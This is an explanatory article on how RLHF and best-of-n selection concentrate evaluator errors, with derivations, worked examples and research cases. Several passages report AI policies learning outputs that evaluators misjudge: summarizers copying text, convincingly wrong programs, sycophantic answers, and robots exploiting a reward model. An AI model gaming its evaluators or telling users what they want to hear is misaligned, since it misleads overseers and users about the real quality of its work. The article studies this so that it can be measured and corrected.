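# How optimization pushes AI policies toward outputs that evaluators misjudge

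## How human judgments train a model, and what counts as an evaluator error

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. It suits tasks such as summarizing an article or answering an open question, where nobody can write a formula for a good result but most people can say which of two attempts they prefer. Developers use it late in building chatbots, after the model has learned to write fluent text. The judgments are sometimes wrong. A person in a hurry may overlook a mistake in an answer and approve it, or reject a correct answer because it is hard to follow. Since at least 2019, researchers have been asking how such errors affect models trained on them.

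Researchers call the model in training a *policy*. For each prompt $x$, it is a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over possible outputs $y$. The *base policy* $\pi_0$ is the model before any optimization on ratings and serves as the reference point. An *evaluator* is whatever scores the outputs, whether a person (a *rater*), a language model (a *judge*) or a plain program.

### From ratings to a reward

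Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual pipeline. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on examples that people have written, then draw two or more outputs from it for the same prompt and ask raters to compare them. Comparing outputs is easier than writing an ideal answer, and comparisons are more consistent than ratings from 1 to 10. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried such ratings in an early version and found that the scores drifted during the run as raters got used to the changing outputs.

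Raters cannot work fast enough to supervise the training itself. Ziegler and colleagues had at most 60,000 human comparisons for a run in which the policy produced two million outputs. Developers therefore fit a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an output and returns a number $r(x,y)$ that predicts how raters would judge new outputs. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, is that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

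$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

The predicted chance that a rater prefers one output over another is 50% if their scores are equal, 73% if the first leads by one point, and 95% if it leads by three. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. Random disagreement among raters averages out, but a mistake that most raters share raises the score of the output they wrongly prefer, just as real quality would.

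Next, in reinforcement learning, the policy generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This can go wrong when nothing restrains the policy. For example, when Ziegler and colleagues rewarded an unrestrained policy for positive-sounding text, it ended up writing strings like "easily easily easily!"

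The restraint is a charge for moving away from the base policy, and two definitions are necessary to state it. The *density ratio* of an output is $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x)$, the number of times more likely that output is under the optimized policy than under the base policy. The *KL divergence* averages the logarithm of this ratio over the outputs that the optimized policy produces:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right].$$

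It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they part. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Training then looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give two reasons for the charge. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the outputs close to those on which the reward model trained, since a reward model is less trustworthy on unfamiliar text. The price matters a good deal. When it is low, a small gap between two scores can shift a large amount of probability from one output to the other, so that, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out, later optimization can magnify errors that looked minor while the reward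 model was being fitted.

Developers still use this pipeline, sometimes without collecting new human judgments. For example, *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the final training stages of a language model, reuses an existing open reward model. Other developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. The best-known version of this one-stage approach is direct preference optimization.

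### Best-of-n

*Best-of-n* applies the same kind of pressure without training. It draws $n$ outputs from the base policy, scores each, and keeps the one with the highest score. Stiennon and colleagues, who used it alongside reinforcement learning, called the result "a mildly optimized policy requiring no training". *Optimization pressure* means how far training or selection moves outputs toward high scores and away from the base policy. In best-of-n, $n$ controls this pressure.

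*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy case in which the base policy has only two possible outputs, one good and one bad, each with probability one half. Best-of-4 returns the bad output only when all four draws are bad, which happens one time in sixteen. The good output then has a density ratio of 15/16 divided by 1/2, or 1.875, the bad one has a ratio of 0.125, and the KL divergence is 0.46 nats. However large $n$ gets, the divergence cannot exceed $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats, which is its value when the policy always returns the good output.

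Earlier papers commonly treated $\log n - (n-1)/n$ as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n from the base policy. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound, which is 0.64 nats in the toy case with four draws. The bound is close to the true value when the base policy rarely produces the same output twice, as with long texts. The formula gives 1.2 nats for best-of-8 and only 5.2 for best-of-512, while the final policies that Stiennon and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning were 14 and 18 nats from the base policy. Yet at the same average reward, raters found best-of-n and reinforcement-learning outputs about equally good, so KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved from the base policy, not how much the score or quality has changed.

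The two methods are also mathematically similar. Best-of-n and the optimal policy in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) both multiply the base policy's probabilities by a function that rises with an output's rank on the score. The function is a power function for best-of-n and an exponential for the optimal policy. This similarity makes best-of-n an easy way to study optimization, and researchers still use it for that purpose. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which examines models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear, applies best-of-n to a supervised policy as one of two optimization methods.

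### True correctness, the human verdict and the training reward

The word "reward" covers several things that can differ. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish them in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, and their programming task illustrates the distinction. In this task, a policy receives a description of an algorithmic problem and writes a Python program to solve it.

The true reward, $R^*$, is 1 if the program passes every unit test for its problem and 0 if it does not. A unit test runs the program on one input and checks the answer. Each problem had 34 unit tests on average. The human reward, $R^{\text{human}}$, comes from a student of computer science or electronic engineering who has ten minutes with the program, may run it on inputs they choose, and then states how confident they are that it is correct. Confidence above 50% counts as approval. The training reward,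 $R^{\text{train}}$, is 1 if the program passes the two simplest tests.

Wen and colleagues used two easy tests as a stand-in for a person's ten-minute check of a program. They chose these after a pilot study in which participants wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs. The stand-in's results correlated with the human verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between one human's verdicts and another's. True correctness, measured by the full set of tests, correlated with the human verdicts at only 0.49.

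A program that finds the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list by trying every possible stretch gives the right answer at once on a list of eight numbers, but would run for days on a list of a million. It earns a training reward of 1 and very likely human approval, but its true reward is 0. Evaluators can also make the opposite error. A tired student may reject a correct program that passes all the tests but is written in a compressed style with one-letter variable names.

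In ordinary RLHF, the training reward is the score from a reward model fitted to human ratings. A policy can raise this score without improving its output in two ways. It can exploit a quirk of the reward model that no person shares, in which case a human reader will notice that the output is bad. It can also exploit a weakness that the reward model learned from the raters. Wen and colleagues consider the second harder for a policy to achieve and more harmful, because it misleads the people who might otherwise reject the output.

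True correctness is an idealization, because even 34 tests can miss a bug. A *gold label* is the best verdict available, whether from the full set of tests, a known answer, or experts with no time limit. An evaluator error is a verdict that disagrees with the gold label. The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the evaluator accepts, and the *false negative rate* is the share of right outputs that it rejects. If 40 programs in a batch of 100 are right and 60 are wrong, an evaluator that rejects 4 of the right ones and accepts 12 of the wrong ones has a false negative rate of 10%, a false positive rate of 20%, and an overall error rate of 16%.

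Those averages can hide large differences between evaluators. As an example, we can compare two hypothetical evaluators in a case where 40 of the 60 wrong programs crash on ordinary inputs and the other 20 fail only on very large ones.

| Wrong programs | Number | Evaluator A accepts | Evaluator B accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash on ordinary inputs | 40 | 8 | 0 |
| Fail only on very large inputs | 20 | 4 | 12 |
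| All | 60 | 12 (20%) | 12 (20%) |

Evaluators A and B have the same false positive rate on this batch, 20%. A accepts one wrong program in five whatever is wrong with it. B catches every crash but misses most of the failures on large inputs, so its rate depends on the mix of programs. In a batch where every wrong program fails only on large inputs, A would still accept 20% of them and B would accept 60%. Error rates can also depend on task difficulty. A rater may find nearly every bug in a ten-line exercise and very few in a competition problem. Errors like B's are *exploitable*, meaning that they favor the policy and that the policy can learn to trigger them.

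### The summarizers that copied

In an early case from 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, on human preferences for four tasks. Two tasks concerned style, and the training went well with only 5,000 comparisons each. The other two were summarizing Reddit posts and news articles, with 60,000 comparisons each from raters supplied by the contractor Scale AI. The raters picked the best of four summaries for each text. They had instructions to mark down information that was not in the source, but no instructions about copying.

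The policies learned to copy from the source text. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that before training, more than 90% of summary sentences on both datasets did not appear in the source. After training, the share fell to 29% for Reddit posts and 2.5% for news articles. The policies copied with some skill, skipping greetings and other preamble, and raters preferred their summaries to the human-written reference summaries on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. However, raters preferred the first three sentences of the source, copied unchanged, to the policies' summaries.

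Ziegler and colleagues disagreed with their own raters. They found the reference summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message, and they thought the raters had tried to save time by using the rule "if the summary copies, then select it". Copying was a good sign of accuracy. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, they found 26 and 29 of the copying policies' summaries accurate, against 6 and 6 for the untrained model, which often made things up. The raters were therefore using copying as a quick way to judge accuracy, and the policy learned to copy.

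Quality control did not catch this in time. Scale AI screened its workers by mixing in benchmark questions that trusted raters had already answered. The summaries in those questions came from the base policy, so the questions stopped resembling the real ones as training changed the policy. The paper's agreement figures were also measured on base-policy outputs. For Reddit summaries, two authors picked the same best summary out of four about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. An author and a rater agreed 46% of the time according to the main text and 38% according to the appendix.

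Ziegler and colleagues named data quality as the limiting factor. They thought that collecting labels continuously during training had made it worse by leaving too little time for checks, so they planned to collect in batches. They also suggested less ambiguous questions, such as asking raters to describe what is wrong with a summary. More broadly, they warned that it is "perilous" to have a model judged by the same pool of people who trained it, because training rewards the model for fitting the quirks of their labeling.

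Stiennon and colleagues followed that plan the next year. They trained raters against the researchers' own judgments, answered questions in a shared chat room and gave regular feedback. Raters then agreed with researchers on 77% of summary pairs, slightly above the 73% at which researchers agreed with each other. That measurement, too, used only summaries from a model that had not yet trained on ratings. On pairs from a single policy after reinforcement learning, the weakest raters' agreement with researchers fell to around 65%. Agreement between researchers fell about as far, so the summaries in those pairs may have been close in quality.

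The researchers also went back to the news articles, where raters still preferred the three pasted sentences to the reference summaries, and largely agreed with the raters. Of 143 comparisons, they looked closely at the 20 in which the raters' preference was strongest. In 13 of these the reference summary left out a key point, and in 10 it included information not in the article. Length explained most of the remaining gap. At least for news, some of what looked like a shortcut in 2019 was probably raters correctly judging the reference summaries to be bad, so the case is weaker evidence of rater error than the first account suggested.

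The central claim is that training against an evaluator's ratings shifts a policy's outputs toward ones the evaluator wrongly accepts. The evaluator's accuracy on the base policy's outputs therefore overstates its accuracy on the trained policy's outputs.

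## Why selection on ratings concentrates evaluator error

In the earlier batch of 100 programs, the evaluator accepts 12 of the 60 wrong ones and rejects 4 of the 40 right ones, an error rate of 16%. If a developer discards every program the evaluator rejected, 48 remain, and the evaluator misjudged 12 of those, or 25%. The error rate rises even though the evaluator is the same, because discarding the rejects removes 48 wrong programs it judged correctly and only 4 right ones it misjudged.

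For the general form, let $e(x,y)$ be the probability that the evaluator's verdict on output $y$ disagrees with the gold label. The error rate under the optimized policy $\pi$ is the average of $e$ over the outputs that $\pi$ produces. Multiplying and dividing by the base policy's probabilities turns this into an average over the outputs of the base policy $\pi_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[e(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\left[e(x,y)\,\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right].$$

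The new error rate is the base-policy average of error times density ratio. (The step needs the base policy to give every output some probability, however tiny, and language models do.) The density ratio itself averages exactly 1 over the base policy's outputs, because the probabilities under $\pi$ add up to 1. Subtracting the base error rate from both sides therefore leaves a covariance:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\left(e, \frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right).$$

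The covariance is positive, and error therefore goes up, exactly when the outputs that the evaluator misjudges tend to be the ones that optimization makes more common. In the batch of programs, the density ratio is 100/48, or about 2.08, for an accepted program and 0 for a rejected one. Multiplying the 12 errors by 2.08 and dividing by the 100 programs gives the 25%.

The identity holds however the policy got from $\pi_0$ to $\pi$, and it requires no intent to mislead. It yields predictions only once something determines the density ratio.

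### The density ratio in training and in best-of-n

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the covariance for both of the usual kinds of optimization. Start with training under a KL charge, where $\beta$ is the price of moving away from the base policy. The policy that does best on that objective has a known form. It multiplies each base probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales:

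$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\left[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\right].$$

The density ratio is an output's exponential weight divided by the average weight $Z$. Their Theorem 1 follows for any bounded statistic $g$ of the outputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\left(g, e^{r/\beta}\right).$$

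Shapira and colleagues write $\beta$ for the inverse of the penalty coefficient, so their exponent is $\beta r$. They study sycophancy, and their $g$ marks answers that endorse a user's false belief. The proof does not depend on that choice, and evaluator error lies between 0 and 1, so it can replace $g$ directly.

For best-of-n, let $U(y)$ be the probability that a fresh draw from the base policy scores no higher than $y$. An output wins when all $n-1$ rivals score no higher, so its density ratio is $n\,U(y)^{n-1}$, and Theorem 3 reads

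$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}n}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = n\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\left(g, U^{\,n-1}\right),$$

assuming no ties. With eight draws, an output at the 99th percentile of scores becomes about 7.5 times more likely and one at the median becomes 16 times less likely.

The best-of-n formula describes the sampling exactly, but the exponential formula describes an ideal that PPO only approximates. In that ideal, two outputs with the same reward keep the same relative odds however strong the KL penalty is. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested this on a transformer small enough that they could compute its whole output distribution, and found that training departed from the ideal. All prompts share the model's weights, so training on a prompt whose checker rejects a wrong answer makes that answer less likely on other prompts too, while training on a prompt whose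 checker accepts it makes it more likely. The formula is therefore a baseline, and real training can make a wrong answer more or less likely than it predicts.

### A worked example

Suppose that on a set of hard prompts the base policy is right 5% of the time, plainly wrong 85% and convincingly wrong 10%. A rater approves these outputs 95%, 5% and 90% of the time. The rater's error rates are therefore 5%, 5% and 90%. On base-policy outputs the total is

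$$0.05 \times 0.05 + 0.85 \times 0.05 + 0.10 \times 0.90 = 0.135.$$

An audit at this stage would find the rater 86.5% accurate. Now let the reward be the approval probability and set $\beta = 0.1$, which weights each output by $e^{10 \times \text{approval}}$. The weights are 13,360 for right outputs, 1.65 for plainly wrong ones and 8,103 for convincingly wrong ones. Dividing each weight by the average under the base policy, 1,480, gives the density ratios.

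| Output | Base share | Approval | Error | Density ratio | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 5% | 95% | 5% | 9.03 | 45.1% |
| Plainly wrong | 85% | 5% | 5% | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| Convincingly wrong | 10% | 90% | 90% | 5.48 | 54.8% |

The error rate is now $0.451 \times 0.05 + 0.001 \times 0.05 + 0.548 \times 0.90$, or about 51.5%. The rater's habits have not changed, but the rater now misjudges about half of the outputs instead of one in seven.

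The policy's accuracy rose from 5% to 45%, but its approval rate rose from 18% to 92%. Anyone reading only the ratings would conclude that the hard prompts were nearly solved.

Convincingly wrong outputs became more common even though the rater prefers right ones. An output gains probability whenever its weight is above the average weight, and the average here is low because 85% of the base policy's outputs are junk, so convincing errors only had to outscore the junk. The rater's five-point preference for right answers starts to matter under much heavier optimization pressure. At $e^{100 \times \text{approval}}$, nearly all outputs are right and error is down to about 6%. Whether a policy gets that far depends on how far training lets it move. If the rater even slightly preferred the convincing errors, more pressure would make matters steadily worse.

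Best-of-8 on the same scores, with ties broken at random, returns a right output if any of the eight draws is right. Otherwise, it returns a convincingly wrong output if there is one. Its outputs are 34% right, 39% convincingly wrong and 27% plainly wrong, and the rater's error is 38%.

On easy prompts, optimizing against the same rater does little harm. Suppose the base policy is right 70% of the time, plainly wrong 29% and convincingly wrong 1%, with the same approval rates as before. The rater misjudges 5.9% of its outputs. After weighting by $e^{10 \times \text{approval}}$, the policy is right 99% of the time and the rater misjudges 5.7% of outputs, mostly by rejecting right answers. Convincing errors have the same weight as before, 8,103, but the average weight is now 9,433, so their share of outputs falls slightly. Replacing the 10 with any other positive multiplier never raises the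 rater's error above 6.1%.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026) applied this kind of reasoning to robots before training them. Its reward model, Robometer, scores a robot's attempt from camera images, and the task was to open the middle one of several drawers. On the untrained policy's attempts, Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but most of these failures made little progress. It scored successes above attempts that opened the wrong drawer only 54% of the time, barely above chance. Fine-tuning on Robometer's scores raised success by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points from 14.1%. Fine-tuning on the simulator's own record of the task raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

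On a block-stacking task, they then predicted, from the untrained policy's attempts alone, which of three arrangements of the objects Robometer training would exploit. In the predicted arrangement, the share of attempts that stacked the wrong block rose from 20% to 69%. It did not rise in the other two. This is good evidence that the reweighting rule holds in actual reinforcement learning, although the evaluator was a model judging pictures and the outputs were arm movements.

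### From biased raters to a tilted reward

The exponential weights are awkward to reason about, and Shapira and colleagues simplify them for weak pressure. When $\beta$ is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and the change in any statistic is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(g, r).$$

If $g$ is a yes-or-no property, the sign of this depends on whether outputs with the property have a higher mean reward than the others. If they do, they become more common. Checking this requires only samples from the base policy. On the hard prompts above, with the price at 1, the approximation predicts an error rate of 19.6%, and the exact rate is 21.5%.

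In RLHF, the reward gap comes from the raters. Consider prompts in which the user states a false belief, and some outputs agree with the user while others correct them. Only comparisons between an agreeing output and a correcting one can separate the two groups' scores, so Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing output and average them over all such pairs. If raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and there are enough of them, this average equals the gap in mean reward. For example, if raters pick the agreeing output 60% of the time in every such pair, the mean reward for agreeing outputs is 0.41 points higher.

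Even if raters favor agreement in most comparisons, weak optimization can reduce it. Suppose that 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so absurd that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of all comparisons, but their average log-odds is slightly negative, so the weak-pressure rule predicts that training will reduce agreement. With a KL penalty coefficient of 1, training increases it instead. The absurd answers nearly disappear, the other 90% have a weight of 1.5 against 1 for corrections, and a policy that agreed half the time now agrees 57% of the time. Shapira and colleagues give a counterexample in the other direction, where the mean gap favors agreement but a few very high-scoring corrections make training reduce it. The mean gap is a useful first check, but it can predict the wrong direction under stronger optimization.

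A guarantee can also be proven when raters' choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, but it is weaker. It requires the bias to be larger than the reward model's average misfit on the mixed comparisons, with that misfit scaled up when some choices are close to unanimous.

Raters may prefer agreement to truth because agreement seems kinder or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter much, models should become more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own prompts than when strangers rate them. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but did not test it.

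Their tests start with the reward model. They took question-and-answer prompts in which a user suggests an answer or challenges the one given, and had a language model write 128 responses to each, 64 under instructions to side with the user and 64 under instructions to correct the user. They then scored the responses with public reward models trained on human comparisons. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score, and the share was similar for reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

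They then applied best-of-n to a different policy, using the same reward model to choose. As predicted, the rate of sycophantic answers rose with $n$ on prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. Because the responses came from another model, the gap was at least a property of the reward model and the prompt, not of one model's writing. But the two sets of instructions also produce different styles, and the researchers note that a reward model may simply give higher scores to an encouraging tone. They did not control for length or sentiment. The prompts are also uneven. In one, the user asks for the model's favorite color and guesses blue, which is not a factual error. A policy trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its starting point, but that comparison covers all the prompts, so it does not test whether the two groups differ. No human rated anything in these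 experiments, so the claim that raters' bias produces the reward gap rests on the proof.

### What a correction would need

Shapira and colleagues also derive a repair. Among all policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the base policy does, they find the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF result. Training reaches it by subtracting a penalty from the reward of every agreeing output:

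$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \beta \log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the base-policy averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ among agreeing and correcting outputs. When agreement does not have the heavier weights, the penalty is zero and nothing changes.

On the hard prompts, applying such a penalty to convincingly wrong outputs gives $\lambda = 0.24$, which cuts their score from 0.90 to 0.66. Their share returns to 10%, the share of right outputs rises to 90%, and the rater's error returns to 13.5%. But somebody has to identify the convincingly wrong outputs during training, and anybody who could do that would not need the rater. Sycophancy is an easier case because a detector that knows which beliefs are false can look for agreement with them without judging the whole answer. Shapira and colleagues still warn that a real detector would make systematic errors, which the policy might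 learn to exploit. They have not tried the minimal penalty in training, but an earlier experiment they cite, by Papadatos and Freedman, found that subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-n.

### Error without bias

The cases so far involve an evaluator biased toward certain wrong outputs. Selection can also mislead when the evaluator is unbiased but rates some outputs less precisely than others.

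Suppose two types of answer are equally common and have the same true quality. The scoring error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for short answers and 2 for long technical ones, which are harder to judge. Both errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero. A short answer scores 2 or more points above the mean only about 3 times in 100,000, because that takes an error of four standard deviations. A long answer does so 16% of the time, because it takes an error of only one. About 5,000 long answers therefore reach that score for every short one. Even if the long answers were a full point worse, they would still outnumber the short ones at that level by about 2,000 to 1.

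The weak-pressure rule does not capture this, because the long and short answers have equal mean scores. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the average exponential weight is 7.4 for long answers and 1.1 for short ones, so optimization raises the long answers' share of outputs from 50% to 87%. The optimized policy's scores overstate its true quality by 3.5 points on average, although the evaluator's average error for each type was zero before optimization.

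Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*, a term from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) proves this. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's estimate, and its true value is no higher. So its error (estimate minus true value) is at least as large as the truly best option's error, which averages zero because the estimates are unbiased.

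Ben-Haim's notes also reproduce Smith and Winkler's figures for equally good options. The estimate for the highest-rated option exceeds its true value by 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error with three options, and by 1.54 with ten. The top rating among ten long answers would therefore overstate that answer's quality by about 3.1 points, compared with about 0.8 for ten short answers.

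Real differences between options reduce the optimizer's curse, because the best option is then chosen more often on merit, but they reduce it less than Smith and Winkler first thought. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, their original paper gave an expected disappointment of 0.22. After a reader found a mistake in the simulation, Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, corrected the figure to 0.54, even though the best option is chosen 73% of the time.

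The same arithmetic applies when developers let a language model propose changes to its own system and keep whichever change measures best. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula in which the winner's true lead over the other candidates is, on average, its measured lead times $h^2$, the share of the variance in measured results that reflects real differences. If half of the variance is noise, then on average half of the lead is too. Keeping only changes that measure as improvements adds to the error. For example, if a harmful change lowers true performance by one standard deviation of the measurement noise but still measures as an improvement, its measured gain overstates its true effect by an average of 1.53 standard deviations.

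Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior expectation, and giving noisier estimates less weight. Suppose that true quality varies among answers with a standard deviation of 1. A score of 2 above the mean should then count as 1.6 for a short answer and 0.4 for a long one, which removes the long answers' advantage. Ben-Haim asks where the prior would come from. In RLHF, the correction also requires knowing how noisy the scores are for each kind of output, and a single agreement figure for the whole dataset does not provide that.

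More ratings also help if the errors are independent. They can correct the errors on the long answers in the example above, but not a shared tendency to find a particular kind of wrong answer convincing. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress from long hours or distressing material could also push many raters' judgments in one direction. They have no data on this effect yet and propose an audit to look for it.

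### When average accuracy carries over

Accuracy on base-policy outputs is a fair guide to accuracy after optimization when the covariance is zero or close to it. The simplest case is an evaluator that is equally reliable on all outputs. For example, a second rater for the hard prompts might err 13.5% of the time on every type of output, approving 86.5% of right ones and 13.5% of wrong ones of either kind. This rater is as accurate on base outputs as the first. Weighting the outputs by $e^{10 \times \text{approval}}$ as before makes the policy right 99% of the time and leaves the rater's error at 13.5%. With the first rater, the policy was right 45% of the time and error reached 51.5%. The raters' average accuracy on base outputs is therefore not enough to determine which one to train against.

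An evaluator that had no part in the training signal also keeps its accuracy under optimization, provided that its mistakes are unrelated to the training reward. This is because the density ratio between the optimized and original policies depends only on that reward. A slow expert check can therefore keep the same low error rate however strongly the policy is optimized. But if the expert falls for the same confident style as the raters, the error rate rises as optimization favors that style.

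Careful data handling before training does not replace these conditions. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a predictive model is accurate, stable and calibrated, the historical data come from randomized treatments, and the analysts use separate samples for fitting and evaluation. The model still recommends a treatment whose true outcome is zero, while predicting a result comparable to the best that any treatment could achieve. Its only flaw is that it has the wrong shape in a region that barely affects its accuracy on the historical data, and maximizing the prediction selects a treatment in that region.

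## How high error can climb when optimization is limited

The worked examples above assumed full knowledge of how the evaluator treats each kind of output. A developer who audits an evaluator usually learns less, perhaps only that it misjudges 1% of the base policy's outputs. Under unlimited optimization, that error rate could rise to 100%, because the policy could end up producing a single misjudged output every time. But if the optimization has a known limit, the developer can calculate the highest error rate it allows.

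Only errors in the policy's favor matter here, since selection tends to discard outputs that the evaluator wrongly rejects. The *error region* is the set of wrong outputs that the evaluator accepts, and $p$ is the chance that the base policy produces an output in it. The worst possible evaluator scores every output in that region above every output outside it.

### The ceiling for best-of-n

Best-of-n can return an output only if one of its $n$ draws produced it, so no output becomes more than $n$ times as likely as under the base policy. The density ratio $n\,U^{n-1}$ from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* is also at most $n$, because $U$ never exceeds 1. The error region's probability can therefore rise from $p$ to at most $np$.

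The exact worst case is a little lower. All $n$ draws miss the error region with probability $(1-p)^n$. Under the worst evaluator a single hit is enough to win, so the error rate is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 1\%$ and $n = 64$ draws, $1-(1-p)^n$ is about 47%, while $np$ is 64%. With eight draws, the two figures are 7.7% and 8%.

These numbers assume that every prompt has the same 1% chance of a misjudged output. Suppose instead that on 1% of prompts the policy gives only wrong answers and the evaluator accepts them all, while on the rest the evaluator makes no mistakes. The average error rate is still 1%, but optimization can't raise it, because the rate is already 100% on the bad prompts and the evaluator has no errors to exploit on the others. For a given average, the error rate can grow most when errors are spread thinly over many prompts.

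### The ceiling under a KL limit

For a policy trained by reinforcement learning, the natural limit is its KL divergence from the base policy. The tool here is the data-processing inequality, which says that lumping outcomes into coarser groups never increases the KL divergence between two distributions. Lump all outputs into two groups, inside and outside the error region, and let $s$ be the region's share under the optimized policy. Then

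$$s\ln\frac{s}{p} + (1-s)\ln\frac{1-s}{1-p} \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The left side is zero at $s = p$ and grows as $s$ rises above $p$, so a limit on the divergence also limits $s$. Suppose $p = 1\%$ and the limit is 2 nats. At $s = 0.58$, the misjudged outputs contribute $0.58 \times \ln 58$, or 2.355, and the outputs outside the region contribute −0.360, so the left side is 1.995. The error rate can therefore climb from 1% to about 58%. A policy reaches this rate by making every misjudged output 58 times as likely and every other output a little less than half as likely. Ideal training with a KL penalty changes the probabilities in this way if the reward has one value inside the region and a lower one outside. A limit of 0.1 nats allows an error rate of about 8%, and a limit of $\ln(1/p)$, which is 4.6 nats here, allows any error rate.

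To compare this with best-of-n, we need best-of-n's divergence, which is the average of the log density ratio $\ln n + (n-1)\ln U$ over winning outputs. A winning output's $U$ is the largest of $n$ uniform random numbers, so $\ln U$ averages $-1/n$. The divergence is therefore $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, the bound from Beirami and colleagues. The comparison below uses a 1% base error rate.

| Draws | KL divergence | Worst case for best-of-n | Worst case for any policy at that divergence |
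|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.20 nats | 7.7% | 41% |
| 19 | 2.00 nats | 17% | 58% |
| 64 | 3.17 nats | 47% | 80% |
| 512 | 5.24 nats | 99% | 100% |

Best-of-n has a lower error rate than the worst policy at the same divergence because it reorders all outputs by score, so some of its divergence comes from favoring one acceptable output over another. An arbitrary policy can use all of its divergence to move probability into the error region.

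Real training runs go well past the useful range. One of Stiennon and colleagues' summarizers reached a divergence of 14 nats from its base policy. At that distance, an error with a base probability of one in a billion could in principle reach 70% of outputs, and no audit would have found it beforehand. Long outputs can easily diverge this far because the divergence adds up over the tokens (the word fragments a model writes one at a time). For example, a 200-token answer that diverges by 0.1 nats per token is 20 nats from the base policy.

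Errors also have sizes. For that case *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) uses the Donsker–Varadhan formula. For any error measure $h$ and any $\lambda > 0$, the formula implies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[h] \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[e^{\lambda h}\right]\right).$$

If $h$ is 1 in the error region and 0 elsewhere, the best choice of $\lambda$ gives the 58% again. If $h$ is a normally distributed scoring error with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the best choice gives a ceiling of $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. In the earlier example with short and long answers, the larger standard deviation was 2 and the optimized policy was 2.05 nats from the base policy. Its scores overstated its quality by 3.5 points, close to the ceiling of 4.05. If huge errors are common enough that the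 average of $e^{\lambda h}$ is infinite for every $\lambda$, a KL limit gives no ceiling.

### Quantilizers

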